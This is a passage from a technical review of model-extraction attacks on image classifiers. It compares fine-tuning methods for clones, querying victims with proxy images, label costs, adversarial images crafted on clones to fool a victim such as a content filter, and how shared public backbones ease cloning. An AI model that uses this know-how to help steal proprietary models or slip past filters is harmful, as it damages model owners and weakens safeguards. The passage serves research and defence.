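The finding also depends on giving the later layers random weights, which most attackers have no reason to do. When those layers started from their pretrained weights instead, freezing nothing was often best on FashionMNIST, and the number of frozen layers mattered less. The finding is mainly about how many layers of a public model to keep, and is a weaker guide to how many to freeze if the attacker keeps them all.

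### How full fine-tuning damages good features

The proof by Kumar and colleagues that full fine-tuning can distort good features is easiest to follow in a tiny example. Suppose an image has two properties, x₁ and x₂, and the model computes

$$\text{prediction} = v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

where b₁ and b₂ belong to the backbone and v is the head. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1. The features are perfect, and the head only needs to reach v = 2. In every training image, however, x₂ happens to be zero.

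- **Linear probing** moves v to 2, and the model is right on all images.
- **Full fine-tuning** from v = 1 corrects v and b₁ equally, so both end at √2. Their product is 2, which fits the training images. But b₂ gets no correction and stays at 1, so the model multiplies x₂ by about 1.41 instead of 2.
- **Probing first** sets v to 2. The training error is then zero, and full fine-tuning has nothing left to change.

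Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. The first two columns below are for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, and the others are averages over all their benchmarks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 test | STL-10 test | Images like the training set | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.3% | 82.4% | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 91.8% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 66.2% |
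| Probing first, then all layers | 97.5% | 90.7% | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The training sets had 20,000 images or more, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the damage. Early stopping didn't prevent it. Even when the learning rate and stopping point were chosen using the shifted test images, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on two test sets that closely resembled the training data. Linear probing before full fine-tuning also doesn't always help. On satellite photographs like those in the training set, it scored 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for full fine-tuning alone, possibly because the pretrained features were poor.

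### When to train the early layers

If the target images look different but the classes stay the same, training only the early layers may be enough. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took models that already did the right task and adapted them to altered data by training one part of the network at a time and freezing the rest.

| What changed | Best part to train | That part alone | All layers |
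|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures became noisy or blurred | first block | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| Tissue slides came from a different hospital | first layer | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| Familiar classes contained new subtypes | a middle block | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Satellite pictures came from other places and times | last three layers | 44.9% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-10 labels were in reverse order | last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% |

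Noise and blur change the pixels, so the first block can learn to compensate while the rest of the network keeps working. When the labels are reversed, the features are still correct, and only their assignment to classes has to change. The researchers also tested damage to the network itself by adding random noise to the weights of one block. When the first block was damaged, training that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for training all layers and 33.7% for training only the last layer.

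An attacker who doesn't know what has changed can set each layer's learning rate automatically during training. Lee and colleagues divided the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights and gave layers with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. In a single run, this matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets compared, though it usually did worse than training only the best hand-picked block.

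These results apply to only some clones, because the source and target always had the same classes. A clone usually needs a new head for the victim's classes, and perhaps new late features too. Training early layers makes most sense when a public model for the same task already exists and the victim's images come from a different camera or scanner.

### Adapters and LoRA

Adapters and LoRA change a backbone's features without changing its original weights. An adapter is a small network inserted into a transformer layer. It compresses the layer's features h to a much shorter list, applies a non-linear function σ, expands the result to the original length and adds it to h:

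$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}h)$$

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, instead adds a correction to an existing weight matrix W. The correction is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is 768 × 768, it holds 589,824 weights. With a rank of 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so together they hold 6,144 weights, about 1% as many. One of the two normally starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the pretrained backbone. After training, the attacker can add BA to W and run the clone as an ordinary network.

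*Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 such light methods with linear probing and full fine-tuning on 19 tasks. Each task had 1,000 labelled images, and the backbone was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table shows percentage accuracy on some of the tasks.

| Task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Adapters |
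|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1 | 62.4 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Kinds of scene (397 classes) | 53.2 | 36.8 | 55.5 | 55.4 |
| Textures (DTD) | 65.7 | 61.9 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 41.5 | 88.9 | 88.5 | 90.0 |
| Distance to the nearest object | 35.1 | 60.9 | 63.9 | 63.6 |
| Grades of diabetic eye disease | 74.6 | 73.6 | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Average over all tasks | 61.9 | 70.0 | 76.5 | 77.2 |
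| Backbone weights trained or added (millions) | 0 | 85.8 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Full fine-tuning scored about 16 points lower than freezing the backbone on CIFAR-100 and the scenes, but 47 points higher on house numbers. LoRA and adapters came close to or beat the better of these two methods on every task in the table, so they are a good choice for an attacker who doesn't know which kind of task they have. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the modules having enough capacity to learn new features while being small enough to limit overfitting.

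The attacker's choice of module matters much less. Training only the backbone's existing offsets, about 0.1 million parameters, averaged 75.6%. Randomly skipping layers during training considerably improved the accuracy of all the light methods.

The choice of method affects individual predictions more than accuracy. On textures and eye disease, most pairs of light methods disagreed on about 20% of the test images, despite having similar accuracy and using the same backbone and training data. The choice could therefore also affect a clone's fidelity to its victim, though the study had no victim to compare with. An attacker can exploit the disagreement by training several clones and taking a majority vote, which raised accuracy on most of the datasets.

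Light methods also preserve a backbone's performance on unfamiliar images. Mai and colleagues trained CLIP on 100 images per ImageNet class and tested it on four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches. LoRA averaged 55.9% accuracy on these, compared with 42.5% for full fine-tuning. But averaging the fully fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which an attacker can do without further training, gave better results than the light methods on both ordinary and altered images.

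### Taking features from an earlier layer

Attackers can also keep the whole backbone frozen and attach the new head somewhere other than the end. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, using nearly 90,000 linear probes across 15 vision models and 18 datasets. They compared positions inside each layer as well as the layers themselves.

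The best position was usually in the middle of a layer's feedforward part, just after its non-linear function. It was often in the last layer, but an earlier layer could be better on unfamiliar images. For a DINOv3 model with about 300 million weights, the best position improved on the usual one by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 4.1 points on aircraft models and 7.0 points on quick hand drawings. Across datasets, the gain tended to be larger on harder tasks (rank correlation 0.87). *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) attributes the final layers' weakness to the mismatch between pretraining and target data.

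These gains are upper limits, because the researchers picked each position by its test accuracy. Always using the feedforward position in the last layer improved this DINOv3 model by only 0.4 points on average. The feature vectors at that position are also longer than the usual ones, so the head has more weights to learn from the same images.

Fazla and colleagues tried a cruder version, in which they deleted the later layers of their small network. With all the CIFAR-10 target data, the best shortened network reached 77.4%, compared with 74.2% for the best full-length one, and had about half as many trained weights. Both experiments suggest that the last layers of a public model can hurt performance on a distant task, even when the earlier ones are useful.

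### How layer choice, data and distance interact

Scarce data favours training less of the network, but a target task far from the pretraining task favours changing more of it. The hardest case for the attacker is a distant task with few images, where the light methods most clearly outperform both linear probing and full fine-tuning.

Results on the texture dataset show the effect of training set size. Mai and colleagues used 1,000 images, or about 21 per class, and linear probing beat full fine-tuning by 3.8 points. Hergenröther and Orvieto used the standard training set, which has at least 40 images per class, and full fine-tuning won on all six of their backbones, by four points on average. This fits an earlier result by Kornblith and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, in which full fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 images per class.

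But that threshold isn't reliable. Mai and colleagues had about 100 images per class on a ten-class satellite task, and linear probing still beat full fine-tuning, 90.0% to 88.1%. When they used the full training sets, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on all three tasks they tested. Methods that trained 2 to 5% as many weights matched full fine-tuning on the two tasks far from ImageNet and beat it on CIFAR-100. More data therefore makes full fine-tuning safer, but not necessarily the best choice.

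Studies disagree about whether LoRA or full fine-tuning is more accurate. On textures, Hergenröther and Orvieto found LoRA ahead on five of six backbones, usually by 1.7 points. In *Fine-Tuning of Transformer models with Frames* (2026), full fine-tuning had the best average across a wider set of image tasks, including textures. In *DinoDental* (2026), LoRA was slightly ahead on one set of dental X-rays, with a mean average precision (a score that combines missed findings and false alarms) of 95.83% against 95.47%. These gaps are small enough to depend on how carefully each team tuned each method.

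*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) found a much larger gap when training models to mark the manipulated pixels in a photograph. With little training data, the largest model scored 0.774 with LoRA and 0.681 with full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two smaller models trained unstably under full fine-tuning and scored 0.221 and 0.110. Classifying whole images is a different task, so a cloner shouldn't expect gaps this large, but the result shows that full fine-tuning can still fail with a current backbone.

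With a better backbone, the choice of which layers to train matters less on familiar tasks. A linear probe on the largest *DINOv3* model scores 96.0% on CIFAR-100 and 92.4% on bird species when trained on the full training sets, so fine-tuning the backbone can add little. The choice can still matter on specialised images. On one dental dataset in *DinoDental*, a smaller DINOv3 model reached 78.03% with a frozen backbone and 91.67% with full fine-tuning.

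The choice of layers made little difference in Mai and colleagues' comparison on eye disease, where all 16 methods scored between 73.6% and 76.3%. An attacker on this task would do better to look for more images or a more suitable source model. For other tasks, it is enough to train one clone each with linear probing, LoRA and full fine-tuning, and compare them on validation images.

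## What does querying the victim add to the attacker's own data?

An attacker who already has suitable images gains little besides labels from querying the victim. On CIFAR-10, clones did about equally well whether they trained on the victim's answers or on correct labels. Queries help more when the attacker has few suitable images or would need a specialist to label them. A clone trained on the victim's answers also picks up some of the victim's own mistakes, which matters to attackers who want to fool the victim.

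### The same images with different labels

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) trained clones on a random part of the victim's own training set and varied only the labels, using the correct labels, the victim's hard labels or its soft labels. On CIFAR-10, the three clones were nearly equal in accuracy. The soft-label clone reached 79.21% with 10% of the training images and 92.09% with 50%, compared with the victim's 95.54%. The victim's answers didn't speed up training either, except for a small benefit from soft labels when the attacker had only 5% of the images. The paper concludes that the victim serves mainly as a "labeling oracle", or source of labels.

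These CIFAR-10 clones probably started from random weights. Shafran and colleagues followed the training setup in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020), which introduces its ResNet-18 clone without mentioning pretrained weights. The score of 79% from 5,000 images also suggests a random start, since it is about ten points below what Oliynyk and colleagues got from a pretrained ResNet-18. But the finding doesn't depend on a random start. When Shafran and colleagues repeated the comparison on Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Indoor-67 with ResNet-34 clones that started from ImageNet weights, the victim's answers again gave little advantage over correct labels.

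This result was easier to get because the queried images came from the victim's own training set. A well-trained network labels nearly all of its training images correctly and with high confidence, so its hard labels are almost identical to the true ones and its soft labels add little. Real attackers rarely have the victim's training set. On 5,000 new images, a victim with 95.54% accuracy would give about 220 wrong labels, and its probabilities would vary more. The results are therefore strong evidence that correct labels are enough, but weaker evidence that the victim's answers never add anything to them.

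*Knockoff Nets* makes a similar comparison for a different purpose. Orekondy and colleagues trained their victims on correct labels, then trained clones with the same architecture and ImageNet weights on the victims' soft labels for the same images.

| Task | Victim's training images | Correct labels (the victim) | Soft labels, same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 23,300 | 78.8% | 82.6% |
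| Bird species | 6,000 | 76.5% | 70.3% |
| Indoor scenes | 14,300 | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Grades of eye disease | 34,100 | 58.1% | 54.3% |

The victim's soft labels did better than correct labels on everyday objects but did up to six points worse on the other three tasks. Orekondy and colleagues attribute the improvement on everyday objects to reduced overfitting. The victims and clones may also have been trained with different settings, so this comparison is less exact than Shafran and colleagues', but it shows no general advantage from using the victim's answers.

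Soft labels may even reduce a clone's accuracy. *SecurityNet* reports attacks on 389 public classifiers, in which ResNet-18 clones trained on each victim's soft labels for half of its training images. More accurate victims tended to produce less accurate clones, with a correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-10 and −0.84 on ImageNet. If the clones had trained on correct labels instead, the choice of victim would have made no difference.

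The training in that study lasted only 30 epochs, however. Its CIFAR-10 clones reached 80% of their victims' accuracy on average, while Shafran and colleagues' clone reached 96% with the same share of the training set. Some of the failures in *SecurityNet* may therefore come from the short training rather than from a limit on what an attacker can do.

### What the labels cost

If the victim mainly supplies labels, the attacker can compare its price with an annotator's. Shafran and colleagues write p for the price of a label, c for the cost of collecting an image and n for the number of images. With the subscript a for the attacker, querying saves money if

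$$n_a(p_a+c_a) < n(p+c)$$

For CIFAR-10, the researchers set the cost of collecting images to zero because the web has many pictures of cats and trucks. Amazon's labelling service charged four cents per image in 2024, or $2,400 for all 60,000 images. Google's would have cost $2,000. They then ask how much an attacker could pay per query before spending more than $2,400.

Their first case is the data-free attack by Truong and colleagues, which uses no real images. A generator network learns to produce images on which the clone and the victim disagree as much as possible. The clone then trains to match the victim on those images, and the two steps alternate. Because the attacker can't see inside the victim, the generator has to learn from the victim's answers to slightly altered images, which takes many queries. With 20 million queries, the CIFAR-10 clone reached 92% of the victim's accuracy.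 Such an attacker breaks even at a price of $2,400/20,000,000, or 0.012 cents, per query.

In the second case, the attacker has 3,000 in-distribution images and breaks even at $2,400/3,000, or 80 cents per query. Shafran and colleagues don't compare these break-even prices with actual query prices, so the table includes the price Orekondy and colleagues reported in 2018, $1 to $2 per thousand queries.

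| What the attacker labels | Number of images | Amazon's annotators | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | $2,400 | $60–120 |
| 5% of CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | $120 | $3–6 |
| Images from the data-free attack | 20 million | – | $20,000–40,000 |

The data-free attack is clearly poor value for a task like this, unless the attacker can run the victim on their own device and pays no fees. For the same real images, queries cost 20 to 40 times less than annotators, although the query price is six years older than the annotation price. Shafran and colleagues, by contrast, write that the victim is not necessarily cheaper than an online labelling service. The saving is only about $115 for 3,000 images, and a data-only attacker who pays that much more leaves no trace in the owner's records.

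The 3,000-image case also compares models of unequal accuracy. The $2,400 pays for the labels used to train a 95.54% accurate classifier, but a clone made with 5,000 images reached only 79.21%, and one made with 3,000 would presumably do worse. Starting from a public pretrained model closes much of this gap. Oliynyk and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-18 reached 89% with 5,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, about the same accuracy as the data-free attack achieved with 20 million queries. Annotating those 10,000 images would cost $400.

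### When the attacker has the wrong images

Querying the victim matters more to an attacker who lacks in-distribution images, because proxy images have no correct labels for the victim's task. For example, an annotator couldn't assign a bird species to a photograph of a sofa. A bird classifier will still return probabilities for it, and a clone can learn from them.

Shafran and colleagues explain why this can work with a simple classifier that separates two classes by the line y = αx. Suppose the attacker only cares about inputs with x between 20 and 80. If the same line continues outside that range, the attacker can work out α, and so the whole boundary, from two well-chosen points there. If the line bends outside the range, points there give little information about the boundary inside it. With one extra line on each side, the attacker needs at least six points, and with two on each side,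 at least ten. Proxy data therefore helps to the extent that the victim classifies unfamiliar images by the same rules as familiar ones.

To test this on real networks, the researchers changed the victim to give plausible but false answers for any image on which its confidence fell below a threshold. Clones that relied on proxy data lost much of their accuracy, and some did worse than clones made without proxy queries. Some of the victim's ordinary images also fell below the threshold, so its accuracy dropped too, from 95.5% to 84.1% at one of the stricter settings. The researchers present the method as an experiment, not a defence.

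The clone's accuracy depends heavily on how close the proxy data is to the target's data. Truong and colleagues used three public datasets to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Their clone reached 93.5% with CIFAR-100 images, at most 66.6% with house numbers and at most 37.2% with handwritten digits. A clone of an easier target, a house-number classifier, exceeded 84% even though the attacker sent only random pixels.

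A few in-distribution images can be worth more than many proxy images. Shafran and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 attacker a total of 50,000 queries, some for real CIFAR-10 images and the rest for other data:

| CIFAR-10 images | Remaining queries | Accuracy with hard labels | Accuracy with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | random pixels | 26.4% | 47.2% |
| 500 | house numbers | 68.1% | 75.3% |
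| 5,000 | random pixels | 81.3% | 82.6% |

With 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, extra queries of any kind added at most 1.4 points. The pretrained ResNet-18 of Oliynyk and colleagues reached 82% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and no proxy data, so a good source model may provide much of the performance that these attackers needed tens of thousands of queries to reach.

### Why probabilities matter for proxy data

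The table above also shows that soft labels help most when the images are least suitable. A hard label for a sofa sent to a bird classifier is close to arbitrary. The full probabilities at least show which species the victim finds slightly more sofa-like, and so which features it associates with each. Atli and colleagues measured the difference using ImageNet photographs as proxy data:

| Victim's task | Classes | Clone with soft labels | Clone with hard labels |
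|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Grades of eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

They relate the loss to the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more information when there are many classes. That fits the results for birds and objects, but the loss was 17.5 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and less than one point on traffic signs, which have 43.

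Hiding only some of the probabilities does little to protect a model from cloning. In Orekondy and colleagues' tests on everyday objects, clones trained on hard labels kept 76 to 84% of the accuracy they had with full probabilities. They kept 91% with the top two probabilities, 96% with the top five, and 99% with all probabilities rounded to two decimal places.

In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tried to get more from hard labels by using active learning to choose the queries. Their attacker had 120,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs and trained small networks from random weights. The table gives the clones' fidelity in percent.

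| Victim's task | 10,000 random queries | 30,000 random | 30,000 chosen | All 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91.6 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8 | 76.8 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Traffic signs | 67.7 | 83.8 | 86.7 | 93.7 |

Choosing which photographs to query added one to three points of fidelity at 30,000 queries. Seeing the victim's probabilities helped much more. With 10,000 chosen queries, replacing hard labels with soft ones raised fidelity from 95.8% to 98.6% on digits, from 64.2% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.7% to 86.9% on traffic signs. Tripling the chosen queries to 30,000 with hard labels gave about the same scores. Pal and colleagues didn't use pretrained clones, which might have needed fewer queries with either kind of label.

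### Where proxy data fails

In *SecurityNet*, clones did worse when the attacker used ImageNet photographs instead of half the victim's training set. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.0% for CIFAR-10, 21.4% for birds, 27.8% for house numbers and 41.7% for CIFAR-100. The bird clones did badly even though ImageNet contains many birds and the attacker had about 20 times as many images as before. Orekondy and colleagues got far better results on birds with the same kind of data, which *SecurityNet* attributes to both their victim and clone using ImageNet weights.

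Proxy data can also leave gaps in particular classes. When Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it labelled few of them "deer" or "horse". The clone recognised only 79% of horses, compared with the victim's 96%, and 84% of deer, compared with 95%. On cats it was only three points behind. Looking for more photographs that get the rare labels requires further queries. Proxy data also needs variety. Clones trained on answers to retina scans reached only 3.9 to 41.9% on the other four tasks.

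Orekondy and colleagues built a method that learns which categories of photograph to send to the victim, partly by favouring those it classifies confidently. With ImageNet photographs, the method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 69.7% on birds and from 66.5% to 69.9% on indoor scenes, but lowered it from 47.7% to 44.6% on eye disease. They found that the eye-disease victim was confident about every image, whether or not it showed an eye, so its confidence didn't help identify useful photographs.

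### When labels need an expert

Shafran and colleagues make an exception to their conclusion for medicine. Anyone can label a photo of a cat or a truck, so those labels cost about four cents each, but grading a retina scan takes a specialist. If a specialist charged five dollars per image, 5,000 labels would cost $25,000. The same number of queries would cost $5 to $10 at the 2018 price, and even at a hundred times that price they would cost far less than the specialist.

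An attacker who queries the victim still has to find the scans. On eye disease, the clones in *Knockoff Nets* scored 54.3% with the victim's own images and 47.7% with ImageNet photographs, so unrelated pictures were a poor substitute. Querying therefore helps most when the attacker can get medical images but not labels for them. Raj and colleagues attacked the gallbladder-cancer classifier under these conditions, and even their best clone fell well short of the victim. The labels are also only as accurate as the victim. One that is right on 71% of eye images, like the model Atli and colleagues trained, would mislabel more than a quarter of new ones.

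### The victim's particular mistakes

Correct labels don't show which mistakes the victim makes. Suppose a bird classifier confuses two species of sparrow because its owner mislabelled some of the training pictures. A clone trained only on the attacker's own correctly labelled data won't learn that confusion, though it may share mistakes that come from hard images or from starting with the same pretrained model.

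For someone who wants a working product, this is an advantage. It is a drawback for an attacker who wants to craft images that fool the victim, such as a banned picture that passes a content filter. Such attackers usually compute the changes on a clone, whose weights they can see. Pal and colleagues used a simple method of this kind. For an image x with label y, it computes how the clone's loss L changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the loss:

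$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

They altered test images this way and counted how many the victim misclassified. The ranges cover their different ways of choosing queries, and the last column shows results for the earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues.

| Victim's task | Clones from *ACTIVETHIEF* | Clones from the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 47.8–59.6% | 40.3% |
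| CIFAR-10 | 84.3–85.8% | 82.6% |
| Traffic signs | 93.3–93.8% | 84.8% |

These figures don't show how much the queries contributed, because the experiment didn't include a clone made without them. They also count images that the victim would have misclassified anyway. And ε was 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range if pixels run from 0 to 1. A change that large could confuse a classifier even if the clone were poor.

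Altered images often fool networks other than the one they were made on, so images made on a data-only clone would probably fool the victim sometimes. It is unclear how much the attacker would lose by not querying. Even clones trained by querying copy only some of the victim's errors. Those of Oliynyk and colleagues repeated about a fifth to a half of them after training on 45,000 in-distribution images. An attacker can prepare many altered images offline but eventually has to contact the victim to fool it, and each failed attempt reaches the owner's server.

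### Is it theft if nobody queries the victim?

Suppose a company sells a bird classifier. A rival reads the list of species on the company's website, downloads a public pretrained model, pays annotators to label 2,000 photographs and releases a cheaper product that works almost as well. People disagree about whether this is theft.

One view is that the rival developed its product independently, because the backbone was free to use, the labels came from the rival's own annotators, and nothing in the clone's weights came from the victim. The only thing worth stealing would have been the owner's dataset, and taking that would be theft whether or not anyone trained a model on it. Shafran and colleagues don't discuss the law, but their results support the factual part of this view. They point out that an attacker who already has the right images and labels often doesn't need to extract a model.

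The other view focuses on the owner's loss. Atli and colleagues describe a company's private data and well-trained model as a business advantage, and argue that an attacker who deploys a clone takes that advantage away. They are writing about attackers who query the victim, but a customer who leaves for a cheaper clone costs the owner the same amount however the clone was trained. The rival may also have benefited indirectly from the owner's work, by learning from the original product that the task was feasible and that people would pay for it.

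The owner's loss isn't enough to show theft, because ordinary competition can cause the same loss. A rival who had never heard of the original product could release the same classifier and take the same customers, and few people would call that theft. To distinguish theft from competition, we have to consider what the rival took or how they got it. By that standard, a data-only clone isn't stolen unless the data was, even if the rival set out to copy the product. This standard doesn't settle whether the clone violates trade secret law.

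By the same standard, how much querying takes from the victim is a matter of degree. An attacker who sends in-distribution photographs of cats and trucks gets labels that an annotator would have supplied for a few cents each. If an attacker instead sends unrelated photographs to a bird classifier, nearly everything the clone learns about birds beyond what the public backbone already provides comes from the victim's answers. The second attacker has taken much more of what the owner built, even if both paid the normal fee for every query.

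## Is a victim easier to clone if it was built on a public model too?

A victim built on a public model is easier to clone if the attacker starts from the same public model and has only unrelated photographs to send as queries. If the attacker has images like those the victim was trained on, the model the victim was built on seems to matter much less. The best-known study compares victims that differ in both backbone and accuracy, which makes the effect look larger than it is.

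### Seven victims and one strong clone

In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma built victims for CIFAR-10, Indoor-67 and Caltech-256 from seven public models. Four were ResNets with ImageNet weights, and three were vision transformers pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K (ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, from smallest to largest). In the main experiment, each victim had a frozen backbone and a new head. The attacker sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, received hard labels and set aside a tenth of the labeled photographs for validation.

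Raj and Varma tried four backbones for the clone. On CIFAR-10, a clone built on CLIP reached 77.12% agreement with the ResNet-18 victim, while a ResNet-34 clone reached 64.53%, so a better public model helped even though the victim wasn't built on one. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for a clone built on ViT-L/16, again with only a new head. The last column is a baseline calculated from the two accuracies.

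| Victim's backbone | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | Agreement | Agreement if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74% | 82.97% | 73.20% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 81.96% | 88.92% | 77.85% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.24% | 81.17% | 71.56% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.64% | 83.92% | 75.39% | 71.3% |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.38% | 90.49% | 82.31% | 78.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12% | 93.79% | 91.10% | 88.3% |
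| ViT-L/16 | 97.61% | 94.53% | 94.28% | 92.3% |

Agreement between the clone and the victim rises from 73.20% for the ResNet-18 victim to 94.28% for the ViT-L/16 victim. Raj and Varma attribute this to the large transformers' features, which already separate the CIFAR-10 classes into clear clusters. The victim's head therefore adds little, and a clone with an equally good backbone can learn that head from a few of the victim's outputs. They conclude that owners must choose between accuracy and protection from theft.

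But accurate models agree more often whatever their backbones, and a clone's fidelity tends to level off near its victim's accuracy. If A and V are the accuracies of clone and victim, and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, the expected agreement on ten classes is

$$F_0 = AV + \frac{(1-A)(1-V)}{9}$$

The first term is the share of images that both models get right. The second is the share on which both are wrong and choose the same one of the nine wrong labels by chance. This baseline rises by 25 points between the ResNet-18 and ViT-L/16 victims, while the measured agreement rises by 21. The accuracies alone could therefore explain the whole difference in agreement.

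Some sign of extra similarity remains. The ViT-L/16 clone covered 26% of the distance between the baseline and perfect agreement when it copied the ViT-L/16 victim, and 14 to 18% when it copied the four ResNet victims. This gap is much smaller than the one between 94% and 73%.

Choosing ResNet-18 to make copying harder would also be a poor decision, because the victim would lose 17 points of accuracy and the clone would still be about two points more accurate than the victim.

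Fully fine-tuned victims allow a fairer comparison, because their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were all between 96.5% and 98.4%. The same ViT-L/16 clone agreed with each of them on 90 to 94% of the images. Its accuracy was 92.17% when the victim was ResNet-18 and 91.48% when it was ViT-B/16, so the transformer was no longer easier to clone.

Raj and Varma write that transformer victims again gave higher agreement, but this is clearly true only on Indoor-67, where clones agreed with transformer victims on 54 to 56% of images and with ResNet victims on 41 to 49%. On Caltech-256, the clone agreed with the ResNet-101 victim on 61.67% of images but with the more accurate ViT-B/16 victim on only 56.98%.

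### Good features or the same features?

The clustering explanation requires both backbones to be good, but not to be the same. A supplementary experiment in the same paper helps separate the effects of backbone quality and similarity by giving each clone its victim's own backbone. The next table compares this clone's agreement with the victim to that of the ViT-L/16 clone, in percent. All backbones are frozen.

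| Victim's backbone | CIFAR-10: same / ViT-L | Indoor-67: same / ViT-L | Caltech-256: same / ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.4 / 73.2 | 41.9 / 40.2 | 25.3 / 46.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.4 / 77.9 | 45.2 / 39.6 | 44.9 / 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.5 / 71.6 | 42.7 / 44.7 | 34.6 / 44.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.5 / 75.4 | 39.8 / 36.7 | 38.3 / 56.8 |
| ViT-S/16 | 84.6 / 82.3 | 58.7 / 49.7 | 61.2 / 54.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | 51.5 / 46.8 | 61.1 / 54.7 |

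The table omits ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 because the paper gives two different accuracies for that victim. Both experiments include a ViT-L/16 clone of a ViT-L/16 victim, and the agreement between clone and victim differs by up to two points across the experiments, so gaps of that size may be noise.

For transformer victims, the smaller clone with the matching backbone beat the larger ViT-L/16 clone in all five comparisons, by two to nine points. For ResNet victims, the ViT-L/16 clone usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin. Sharing the victim's features therefore seems to help, but when training on 4,500 hard labels, a better backbone can help more.

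There is a simple reason why the same features should help. If the victim has a frozen public backbone f and a linear head, its probabilities for classes i and j satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_j(x)} = (w_i-w_j)\cdot f(x) + (b_i-b_j)$$

An attacker with the same backbone can compute the features f(x), so the only unknowns are the differences between classes in the head's weights and offsets. ResNet-18 has 512 features, which gives 513 unknowns per pair of classes. In principle, exact probabilities for 513 suitable images are enough to reproduce every prediction, even if the images have nothing to do with the task. This is the equation-solving attack of 2016, and it works because the attacker already has the other 11 million weights. Hard labels give only inequalities, so recovering the head from them takes many more queries.

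Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the effect more directly in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* by keeping the victim fixed and changing only the clone. Each victim had a frozen ResNet-50 backbone and a small multi-layer head. The attacker sent 50,000 ImageNet photographs and trained three clones: one built on the same ResNet-50, one built on a large CLIP transformer, and one ResNet-18 that started from random weights. The table gives their fidelity in percent.

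| Victim's task | Labels | Same backbone | CLIP backbone | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | soft | 98.2 | 73.7 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | hard | 92.8 | 69.1 | 15.8 |
| House numbers | soft | 62.0 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| House numbers | hard | 28.5 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| Food-101 (kinds of dish) | soft | 76.4 | 24.1 | 2.5 |
| Food-101 (kinds of dish) | hard | 54.7 | 20.5 | 3.7 |

The victim's accuracy can't explain these gaps, since all three clones copied the same victim. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, the matching clone also exceeded the usual limit on fidelity. It misclassified 8.5% of the test images but disagreed with the victim on only 1.8%, so it must have repeated more than three quarters of the victim's mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues' clones repeated a fifth to a half. An attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's specific errors therefore benefits a lot from using the same frozen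 backbone as the victim.

This comparison is the best evidence that shared features matter, although it covers only one victim backbone and one alternative. Even a shared backbone isn't always enough. On house numbers, the clone that had the victim's backbone and was trained on hard labels agreed with the victim on only 28.5% of images.

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly large gaps for victims adapted with LoRA. The attacker made 10,000 queries and built the clone on either the same vision transformer as the victim or a different one of the same size. With the standard *Knockoff Nets* attack, using the different transformer cut the clone's accuracy from 85.69% to 41.34% on Caltech-256 and from 70.95% to 6.77% on birds.

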